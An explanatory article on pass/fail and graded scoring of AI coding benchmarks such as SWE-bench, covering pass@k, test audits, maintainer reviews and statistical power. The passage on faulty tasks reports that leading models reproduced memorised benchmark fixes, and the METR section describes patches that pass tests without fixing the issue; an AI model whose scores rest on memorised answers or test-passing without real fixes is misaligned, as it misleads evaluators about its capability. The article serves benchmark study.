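# Pass/fail and graded scoring of AI-generated software

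## What pass/fail and graded scores record

Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems that write software. A benchmark is a fixed collection of programming tasks with an automatic way of scoring each answer. Most coding benchmarks use a pass/fail score. A program runs a set of tests on the submitted code, which scores 1 if every required test passes and 0 if any fails. A graded score has more than two levels, usually between 0 and 1, and can record how close a failing attempt came to working or how good a working one is.

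The systems under test usually combine a language model with software that lets the model read and edit files and run commands. Any score measures the model and that software together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

### How tests turn a patch into a score

Most current practice goes back to *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which built 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects. A task is one piece of programming work, together with the starting code and a way of scoring the result. Each SWE-bench task begins with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed with the project. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It returns a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The project's developers had already fixed the issue, and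 their patch, which changes 33 lines on average, serves as the reference solution. A submitted patch need not resemble it.

The tests come from the same fix. A software test is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the result against an expected one. Jimenez and colleagues ran the relevant test files before and after the developers' fix and sorted the tests by what happened:

- Target tests failed before the fix and pass after it. They check that the requested change works.
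- Regression tests passed before the fix and still pass after it. They check that nothing else broke.

Papers often call the target tests "fail-to-pass" and the regression tests "pass-to-pass". Every SWE-bench task has at least one target test, and the median task has one target test and 51 regression tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the system does not have access to the tests while it works, and that many of the tests in a screened subset of the benchmark have faults.

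To score a patch, the grading program restores the project to its starting state, installs it, adds the test files, applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply and an automatic repair of its formatting fails, it scores 0, even if its code is sensible. SWE-bench gives any other patch a 1 if every target test and every regression test passes, and a 0 if any of these tests fails or is missing from the output. The share of submissions that score 1 is the pass rate, which SWE-bench papers call the resolve rate.

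The format has spread beyond the original 12 projects. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists successors that cover Java and other languages, issues that include images, and longer tasks.

A pass is evidence only about the tests that ran. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a patch can pass every test and still introduce a bug that none of them covers. A false pass is an unacceptable submission that scores 1, and a false failure is an acceptable one that scores 0.

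### Why graders run the code

Before running the code became the usual method, most work compared the text of a generated program with the text of a reference solution, often using BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short word sequences two texts share. Text similarity is an unreliable measure of correctness because programmers can write the same behaviour in many ways, and a single changed character (a "<" in place of a "<=") can break a program that otherwise matches the reference.

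In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) compared the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect solutions to HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems, and found that the two distributions overlapped heavily. Programs that behaved differently from the reference solution often had higher BLEU scores than programs that behaved the same. They also gave a more practical reason for running tests, which is that human developers already judge code that way.

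Text similarity is still used as a secondary measure. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) reports it alongside test results, which are the primary measure. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which presents a code-generation system, found pass/fail results hard to interpret early in training and added CodeBLEU, a text-similarity measure that also compares program structure, as a smoother signal. It never used CodeBLEU to choose between models.

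### Several attempts at one task

A language model can give a different answer each time, so a single attempt is a noisy measurement. Chen and colleagues popularised pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task passes. Their method is to generate n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

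for each task, then average over tasks. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all come from the n − c that failed. Suppose a system makes ten attempts and three pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, which is simply the share that passed. For k = 3 there are 120 ways to pick three attempts, and 35 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71.

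Using the observed rate of 0.30 directly gives 1 − (1 − 0.30)³, or about 0.66. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average.

A pass@k score depends heavily on k. Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, had a pass@1 of 28.8% on HumanEval and a pass@100 of 72.3%. Anthropic also describes pass^k, the probability that all k attempts pass. A system that succeeds three times in four has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

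None of these measures is a graded score in the sense used above, because each attempt still counts as a pass or a fail. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) lists this as a precondition for using pass@k. Running more attempts shows how often a system succeeds, but not how close its failures came to passing. A pass@100 of zero could result from a hundred near misses or a hundred empty patches.

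### What a 0 and a 1 leave out

Two different kinds of information go missing in a pass/fail score, one on each side of the line.

On the failing side, every submission gets the same 0. Jimenez and colleagues looked behind the zeros of Claude 2, their best-performing system at the time, in a setting where it received the files that the reference solution edits. Of its 1,078 patches that applied, 110 passed. Among the other 968:

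- 471 passed no target test and broke nothing
- 436 passed no target test and broke something that used to work
- 35 passed some of the target tests but not all
- 26 passed every target test but broke a regression test.

A developer would treat the last group very differently from the first. Partial credit is the part of a graded score that distinguishes failing submissions by how much they got right. Only 61 of the 968 failures had passed any target test, so there was little partial credit to give. However, these results are from 2023, and the proportions depend on the systems and the tasks.

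Pass/fail scoring gives every passing submission the same score of 1. In one SWE-bench task, the machine-learning library scikit-learn crashes when a user supplies true/false values where a regression model requires numbers. Claude 2 wrote a new function to convert the values, while the reference solution added an argument to a checking function that the code already called. Both patches pass, but Jimenez and colleagues judged the reference solution simpler and more consistent with the rest of the library. A graded score can distinguish passing submissions by how good their code is, and that part of the score can be called a quality score.

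Tests can be used to give partial credit, because a failing submission may still pass some of them. But they can't distinguish between submissions that pass them all, so a quality score for those submissions must come from another source, such as automatic style and complexity checks, human reviewers, or a model judge (a language model that reads and evaluates the code).

A graded score can record partial credit, quality, or both. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scores submissions to 100 tasks against weighted lists of criteria, each describing one property that a submission should have. A submission earns the weights of the criteria it meets, but a few hard requirements can cap the total or set it to zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash earned full credit on 3.8% of its runs and averaged 40.0% across all of them, and the difference is partial credit. The benchmark scores quality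 very little, since criteria judged by a model carry 0.85% of the total weight and most of the others check observable behaviour. Two submissions that meet every criterion both score 1.0, even if they differ in quality in ways the criteria don't cover.

### An example with four patches

In an invented task, the ticket (a short written request for a change) is for a date filter in a command-line tool that displays log files. Six target tests check the new filter, and four regression tests check the features the tool already has. Four patches are submitted.

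| Patch | What it does | Target tests passed | Regression tests passed | Pass/fail | Share of all tests | Share of target tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds the filter in clean code | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Adds the filter but duplicates 300 lines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Adds the filter but mishandles time zones | 5 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| D | Changes nothing | 0 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

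C and D get the same pass/fail score, although C is one bug away from working and D is the original tool. Both graded rules give them different scores.

The share of all tests passed also counts regression tests that passed before anyone touched the code, so Patch D scores 40% for doing nothing. On a real task with the SWE-bench medians of one target test and 51 regression tests, an empty patch would score 98%. To guard against this, Vrdoljak and colleagues build a task only if the untouched code scores exactly 0, a comment-only change also scores 0, and the reference solution scores 1.

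Counting only the target tests removes the free 40%, but a patch that passes all six target tests and breaks an existing feature would then score a full 1. The 26 Claude 2 patches in the last group above passed their target tests and broke existing features. On a task with a single target test, the score can only be 0 or 1, so the rule adds no levels beyond pass/fail.

Patches A and B have identical test results, so no rule based on these ten tests, including those in the table, can give them different scores. Whoever maintains the tool will notice the 300 duplicated lines the next time the filter needs a change, but a score can reflect them only if the grader looks at the code itself.

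### What kind of number a graded score is

Both graded rules score C higher than D, but the gap is 0.5 under one and 0.83 under the other, and nothing about the patches determines which gap is right.

In measurement theory, an ordinal scale records only order, like finishing positions in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences also represent equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. Statements such as "twice as much" require a ratio scale, which also has a true zero, as length does. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, describes measurement as a mapping that must preserve real relations between the things measured, so if one system is at least as capable as another, its number must be at least as large. A sensible graded score for code preserves this order. A patch that scores 0.8 may well be better than one that scores 0.4, but calling it twice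 as good assumes that each tenth of a point represents the same amount of useful work. In the example, the time-zone test that C fails could easily take longer to satisfy than the other five tests together.

This matters because benchmarks report averages. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that averaging is well justified on an interval scale, but that researchers dispute whether test scores ever form one. If one system scores 0.5 and 0.5 on two tasks and another scores 0.1 and 0.8, the first has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.45. Squaring every score keeps the four results in the same order but changes the averages to 0.25 and 0.325, so the second system now ranks higher. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, there is no reason to prefer the first ranking to the second.

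Pass/fail scores do not have this particular problem. They have only two values, so any relabelling that keeps a pass above a fail keeps the averages in the same order. A pass rate also comes from counting solved tasks, so a system with a rate of 40% solved twice as many tasks as one with 20%.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models benchmark score as an S-shaped function of capability, flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. On such a curve, going from 85% to 95% takes about three times as much added capability as going from 50% to 60%, so a system that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as capable.

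### Who uses the score

Whether any of this matters depends on what the reader of the score has to decide.

A buyer choosing a tool wants to know whether it will do the job and how much repair work will follow. For most buyers, the first attempt counts. Brand and Denain regard single-attempt pass@1 as closer to the experience of using a coding tool than results from systems that generate several solutions and pick the best. Consistency matters too. In the results of Vrdoljak and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra earned it in all five runs on 15 tasks, against 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 suits a buyer who can check several attempts and keep the best, while GPT-6 Astra suits one who needs a single attempt to be right. Buyers also have to use and maintain the code afterwards, so the difference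 between patches A and B means extra work for them.

To check whether a new version of a system is better than the last, Anthropic recommends that developers keep two sets of tasks. The first contains tasks the system mostly fails, and shows whether it is learning to do new things. The second contains tasks it already handles, with a pass rate near 100%, so any drop is a warning. Pass/fail scoring is nearly enough for the second set. Partial credit is most useful on the first, where moving from patch D to patch C is real progress but leaves the pass rate at zero.

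An evaluator judging risk wants to know what a system could do. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes autonomous software engineering as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's risk framework. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, warns that flawed coding benchmarks can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to release. A high pass@k can matter more than pass@1 here, since a person with bad intentions can try many times. A false failure is the more worrying error because it makes the system look weaker than it is. The evaluator has little reason to care whether the code looks like patch A or patch B, but would want to know that a system which scored 0 had produced patch C.

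## Checking whether a test pass means acceptable work

A graded score gives more detail than a pass/fail score, but it will contain the same errors if it is built from tests that accept bad patches or reject good ones. The tests therefore need checking first.

To audit a pass/fail score, reviewers look for false passes in a sample of the patches that passed, and for false failures in a sample of those that failed. If p is the pass rate, f the share of passes that are false and g the share of failures that are false, the share of acceptable submissions is

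$$a = p(1-f) + (1-p)g$$

Suppose a system passes 60% of its tasks, but one pass in five is false and one failure in ten is false. Then 48% of its submissions are acceptable and pass, and another 4% are acceptable but fail, so 52% are acceptable in total. The tests give the wrong score to 16% of submissions, but the pass rate is only 8 points too high because the 12% that falsely pass are partly offset by the 4% that falsely fail.

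A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the share of passes that are false. If 10 of 50 randomly sampled passes are false, the true share could plausibly be between about 11% and 33%.

### What maintainers accept

A project's maintainers are the developers who decide which changes to merge into its code. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which maintainers reviewed patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had screened for faults.

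Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether to merge it or request changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, and rated its progress towards being mergeable from 0 to 100%.

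METR mixed in 47 reference solutions, which the projects had once merged. The maintainers knew some patches came from people, but not which ones. They worked on GitHub as usual but could not run the project's automatic checks. METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them to overlook any missing tests, which made the standard easier for the AI patches to meet.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Since all of these patches had been merged before, METR treated 68% as the highest rate any author could expect and divided all acceptance rates by it. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the reference solutions pass the tests.

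After the adjustment, the maintainer acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about 33%.

Dividing by 68% is correct if maintainers accept 68% of all acceptable patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept an unacceptable one. Neither condition is certain. Maintainers may have recognised some human patches, since the code was already in their projects, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too wide. METR's error margins also leave out the uncertainty in the 68% itself. That figure comes from 47 patches, so the true value could plausibly lie between 55% and 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29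 points.

The main analysis also counts every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable, which amounts to setting g to zero in the formula above. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks. They found one task on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. The 31 patches were not a random sample, so this is weak evidence that false failures are rare.

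### Why maintainers refused passing patches

Maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing a patch: it didn't fix the issue properly, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were now due to poor code that passed the tests, rather than to failing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

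METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant only at the 10% level. This estimate comes from lines fitted to five models. When the fit includes only models that were the best available at release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, the estimated trend is that the gap narrowed. The evidence that the gap exists is much stronger. It appears in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

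The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore does not conclude that the models could not write mergeable code, and thinks that better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. The study covers one benchmark and one set of software around the models. Its newest model dates from 2025, so the study does not measure current systems.

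### Verdicts close to the threshold

A yes/no verdict can hide how close a patch is to being mergeable. Maintainers refused 32% of the human patches, yet on average they rated the whole group about 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the patches at least 80%. If all the accepted patches were rated that high, so were about half of the refused ones.

When a patch is close to the threshold, a small matter of taste can decide whether it is accepted. METR attributes part of the 32% to this subjectivity. Some refusals may have had better grounds, since a project's conventions can change in the years after a merge. A patch that needs one variable renamed counts as refused, just like one that needs rewriting.

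To test whether fussiness about small details explains the whole gap, METR counted a patch as acceptable if its maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. The adjusted results were very similar, with maintainer scores still roughly half of the test scores. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of it came from patches that maintainers refused but considered nearly ready, and the rest came from patches with more serious problems.

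Similar audits should, like this one, mix in unlabeled patches known to be good, to measure how often reviewers reject acceptable work. They should also collect a rating with each verdict, to show whether the rejections were close.

### How much repair a passing patch needs

Repair time is another way to measure closeness. In METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

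METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches, including 4 that had passed. None was mergeable as it stood. Every patch had at least three of five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or incorrect | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few new tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
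| Formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

(Two of the tasks needed no documentation.) Passing the tests was associated with a correct core function, as it should be, but there was little visible difference in the other rows between patches that passed and patches that failed. Four patches are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

The reviewers estimated that a developer would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable, and 26 minutes on average for patches that had passed the tests. In one task the model had to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji or accented letter. Its code passed all 26 tests and worked the same way as the human version. But it was longer, repeated checks it did not need and ignored a helper function that the project already had. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation.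 The estimated repair time was 15 minutes.

METR describes these times as very rough. Both projects also have unusually high standards. A team writing a prototype might accept the same patches without changes, so what counts as a false pass depends on who will use the code.

### Finding false passes with more tests

Human review is slow, and more tests could catch some of the same problems. The easiest step is to run tests that already exist. SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed along with their fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran every test file in each project on 877 passing patches from three AI systems. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the reference solution passes. For example, one patch changed how the web framework Django encodes session data and failed an existing test of the matching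 decoder.

Wang and colleagues then used a language model to write tests on which a patch and the reference solution would give different results. They found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand, judging 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct. They could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. The large undecided group matters for anyone planning an audit, because if the issue doesn't specify what should happen in some case, neither a test nor a reviewer can determine whether a patch handles it correctly.

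A more aggressive method is to write wrong patches on purpose. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) first adds tests for code related to the fix that the tests do not yet run. A language model then writes plausible but incorrect variants of the reference solution that pass the benchmark's original tests. Whenever a variant also passes the new tests, the model writes another test to catch it. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The top submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it to fifth place. Of 100 rejected patches that the researchers examined, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

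Stricter tests can also reject correct work. Yu and colleagues had to correct their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests required details specific to the reference solution. Without those tasks, the share of rejected patches is 15.2%.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One task is to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. A new test supplies a non-text password, such as a number, and 25 patches fail because they do not convert it to text. The reference solution does convert it, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention non-text passwords.

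All these estimates are well below the share of passing patches that METR's maintainers rejected. The systems and tasks differ, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from another. But a gap would be expected if many rejections concern code quality, which none of these added tests measure.

### Finding false failures

Tasks that strong systems keep failing are a good place to look for false failures. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI found material faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

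The audit deliberately selected hard tasks, so its fault rate does not represent the whole benchmark. But even if every task outside the audit is sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. Brand and Denain of the research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% were flawed.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. In an example from the code-checking tool pylint, the task was to make diagrams show Python type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which appears nowhere in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test can run.

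In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description never requested. One task in the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

Faulty tasks can also produce misleading passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release history. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks, which means they had seen those tasks in training. On tasks like these, a higher score can reflect a better memory of the benchmark.

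OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, as a replacement. In July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI puts the figure at about 30% and sorts most of the problems into four types:

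- Overly strict tests require details of the code that the description does not specify.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a developer could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading descriptions point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests cause false passes, while the other three types mostly cause false failures. The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage, which engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents chose in 4.1%. The agents may have chosen it less often because an overly strict test produces failed attempts to investigate, whereas a weak test produces only passes.

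By then, leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on these 731 tasks. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, only 66% to 73% are sound, so the models must have passed some broken ones. Low-coverage tests are too few to account for all of these passes, so some probably came from models guessing or remembering details that the description left out.

Expert review on this scale is expensive. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, show that language models can do the initial screening. They gave two models the task description and the target tests, and asked whether every correct fix by a competent developer who had not seen the tests would pass them. They counted a task's tests as too strict only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks where earlier evidence showed whether the tests were too strict, this method flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly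 flagged 4% of the rest. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

To check the flags on SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the excessive requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. If all the newly passing patches on the flagged tasks were acceptable, each of the 30 leading submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks. This is an upper limit because a patch may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks.

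Yu and colleagues' stricter tests lowered the scores of leading submissions by 14.6 points on average, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise them by up to 9 points at the median. The two groups of submissions may not be identical, and language models wrote the new tests in both cases. Even so, SWE-bench Verified evidently passes some incorrect submissions and fails some correct ones, and an audit that looks for only one of these errors will make the scores too low or too high.

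### Failed code that is still worth having

Code that rightly fails its tests can still save its user time. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) asked 49 programmers at a large technology company to rate how useful short AI-written solutions to HumanEval problems would be as a starting point. The programmers rated 42% of the solutions that failed the tests as at least somewhat useful, compared with 97% of those that passed.

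These ratings of a solution's value had a correlation of 0.94 with how little effort it was expected to take to correct, and 0.62 with its pass/fail result. Dibia and colleagues also tried an early form of partial credit. A passing solution scored 1, and a failing one scored between 0 and 1, with a higher score the fewer characters separated it from the reference solution. This raised the correlation with value to 0.70.

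The 42% is not a general rate, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many problems on which tests and text similarity disagreed, and the snippets came from models that are now several years old. The programmers also judged suggestions of a few lines that they could correct on the spot. A failed patch to a large project takes longer to understand, so one that is equally close to a correct solution may be less useful.

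### Which faults better tests can repair

The right repair depends on what the reviewers find:

| Finding | Repair |
|---|---|
| A passing patch misses a case or breaks another feature | Add tests, and run all the project's existing ones |
| The tests require something the description leaves open | Loosen the test or state the requirement |
| The description contradicts the tests | Rewrite the task or drop it |
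| Models remember the solution | Replace the task with an unpublished one |
| A failing patch needs only a small correction | Give partial credit |
| A passing patch works but is hard to maintain | Add a quality score |

Missing tests, missing documentation and formatting errors fall in between. The task description can include requirements for all three, and a program can check the formatting and whether a patch includes any tests or documentation, but whether the documentation is good is a question of quality.

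A changed test needs to be checked for being too strict and for being too loose. Aggarwal and Hu kept a loosened test only if the unfixed code still failed it, the reference solution passed, and patches that had passed before still did. These checks show that the test is not too strict for the known solutions, but they can't show that it has become too loose. The deliberately wrong patches that Yu and colleagues generate would reveal this, because a repaired test should still reject them.

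Better tests would prevent many of the refusals that METR's maintainers based on incorrect or broken behaviour. They would not help with the text-cutting function, which already behaved correctly. Its extra code and the unused helper function should count toward a quality score instead. Reviewers' reasons for refusing work show whether such problems are common enough to justify adding one.

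## Working out whether a graded score will separate systems better

Writing criteria or a partial-credit rule for every task is a lot of work, so it helps to estimate beforehand whether a graded score will separate systems better than a pass rate. A few formulas give a rough estimate, which a small pilot can check.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

When two systems attempt a set of tasks, the signal is the difference between their mean scores. The noise is the standard error of that difference, which is how much the difference would typically vary if someone repeated the evaluation with a fresh sample of similar tasks. With n tasks per system,

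$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B}{\sqrt{\left(\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B)\right)/n}}$$

By convention, a ratio of about 2 or more counts as statistically significant. The ratio grows with the square root of n, so doubling it takes four times as many tasks.

Suppose two systems attempt 100 tasks and pass 2% and 4% of them. Their graded scores average 33 and 40 points out of 100, each with a standard deviation of 17 points. These numbers are invented, but they resemble the results for the weaker models tested by Vrdoljak and colleagues, which all had pass rates between 1% and 4%.

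| Score | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 2 points | 2.4 points | 0.8 |
| Graded | 7 points | 2.4 points | 2.9 |

Only the graded score separates the two systems. The pass/fail comparison would need about 12 times as many tasks to reach the same ratio. The noise is the same in both rows, so the graded score's advantage comes entirely from the larger difference it shows between the systems.

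That may be surprising, because a pass/fail score has the highest variance possible for its mean. Any score s between 0 and 1 satisfies s² ≤ s, so if its mean is p,

$$\text{Var}(s) = E[s^2] - p^2 \le p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The two sides are equal only if every submission scores exactly 0 or 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that the Llama 3 technical report used p(1−p) for fractional scores too, which tends to make error bars too wide. At a mean of 40%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 49 points, when the real one might be 17.

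However, the bound applies only when the two scores have the same mean, and a system's graded mean is usually well above its pass rate. At a pass rate of 2%, the standard deviation of pass/fail scores is only 14 points, which is less than 17.

Lower variance also doesn't help if the difference between the systems' average scores shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation. Suppose a grader gives half the credit for code that compiles, and both systems' code always compiles. Every score is then 0.5 or 1 instead of 0 or 1. This halves both the standard deviation and the difference, so their ratio stays the same.

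### What a pass line throws away

A standard statistical model shows how much information a pass/fail score loses. In this model, the quality of a system's submissions follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a submission passes if its quality is above a threshold. Improving the system raises average quality by a small amount δ.

A graded score that records quality directly rises by δ and has a standard deviation of 1. The pass rate rises by about δφ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at the pass line, and its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). The number of tasks needed depends on the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so the share of the information that pass/fail scoring keeps is

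$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

At a pass rate of 50%, this share is 2/π, or about 64%, so it takes 157 pass/fail tasks to match 100 tasks with a full graded score. The share falls to 34% at a pass rate of 10%, and to 12% at a pass rate of 2%, where it takes 836 pass/fail tasks to match 100 graded ones.

Medical researchers often reduce a graded measurement, such as blood pressure, to a pass/fail result, such as "responded" or "did not respond". *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) describes a study of 21,435 randomised trials that Erik did with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. Two-thirds of the trials had a yes/no outcome. These had more participants on average than the other trials, yet their standard errors were larger and a smaller share of their results was statistically significant.

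The percentages depend on the model's assumptions that quality is normally distributed (or becomes so after a transformation such as taking logarithms), that the difference between systems is small, and that both scores reflect the same underlying quality. Graded scores for code often cluster at a few values, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the size of the loss.

Graded scores can still help separate systems even if only their order is meaningful. Erik notes that the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only order, is 95% as efficient as the usual test on normal data. A grader doesn't need a fine scale either. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, a note on medical statistics, generally favours several ordered categories over two. In the model above, three equally common categories keep 79% of the information, four keep 86% and five about 90%.

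The model also assumes that both systems' scores are equally spread out. Mathias, a commenter on Erik's post, gives the example of two groups with the same mean, where the second has twice the standard deviation of the first. If the cutoff is half of the first group's standard deviation below the mean, 31% of the first group and 40% of the second fall under it, so a yes/no outcome shows a difference that the averages don't. The same can happen with code. A system that earns 60% of the credit on every task has the same average as one that completes 60% of tasks and earns no credit on the rest, but their pass rates are 0% and 60%.

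### Floor and ceiling effects

A floor effect occurs when nearly all scores are at the bottom of the scale, so that systems become indistinguishable, and a ceiling effect is the same problem at the top. For a pass/fail score the two are mirror images. Partial credit, however, adds levels only below the pass line. The last column of this table extends the model to a score that rises with quality up to the pass line and is the same for every passing submission:

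| Pass rate | Information kept by pass/fail | Information kept by average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | over 99% |
| 10% | 34% | 97% |
| 50% | 64% | 73% |
| 90% | 34% | 27% |
| 98% | 12% | 8% |

When most submissions fail, partial credit recovers nearly all the separation between systems that pass/fail scoring loses. It does slightly worse than pass/fail when most submissions pass, because the average then depends heavily on how badly a few submissions failed. In this model, the two methods perform equally at a pass rate of about 65%. When nearly all submissions pass, a benchmark needs harder tasks or a quality score to separate systems.

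Graded scores can also bunch near the bottom of the scale when a task is very hard. On the hardest task used by Vrdoljak and colleagues, adding a new export format to a compiler called CirC, all seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7%. Such tasks were rare. Of 699 model-task combinations, only 14 scored zero on every run and 26 earned full credit on every run.

### When extra levels make things worse

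The extra levels in a graded score can be noise. Suppose system A passes 50% of 100 tasks and system B passes 40%. The difference is 10 points, or 1.4 times its standard error of 7.0 points. Now suppose half the weight goes to a style score that is random, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The difference halves to 5 points, but the standard error falls only to 4.1, so the ratio drops to 1.2. The new score needs 37% more tasks to separate the systems as well as pass/fail scoring did.

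The extra levels can also measure something other than task completion. If the style score rewards long comments, B might average 70 on it and A only 50. B then leads by 55 to 50 overall, although it completes fewer tasks. Adding tasks will make this ranking look more certain but won't correct it.

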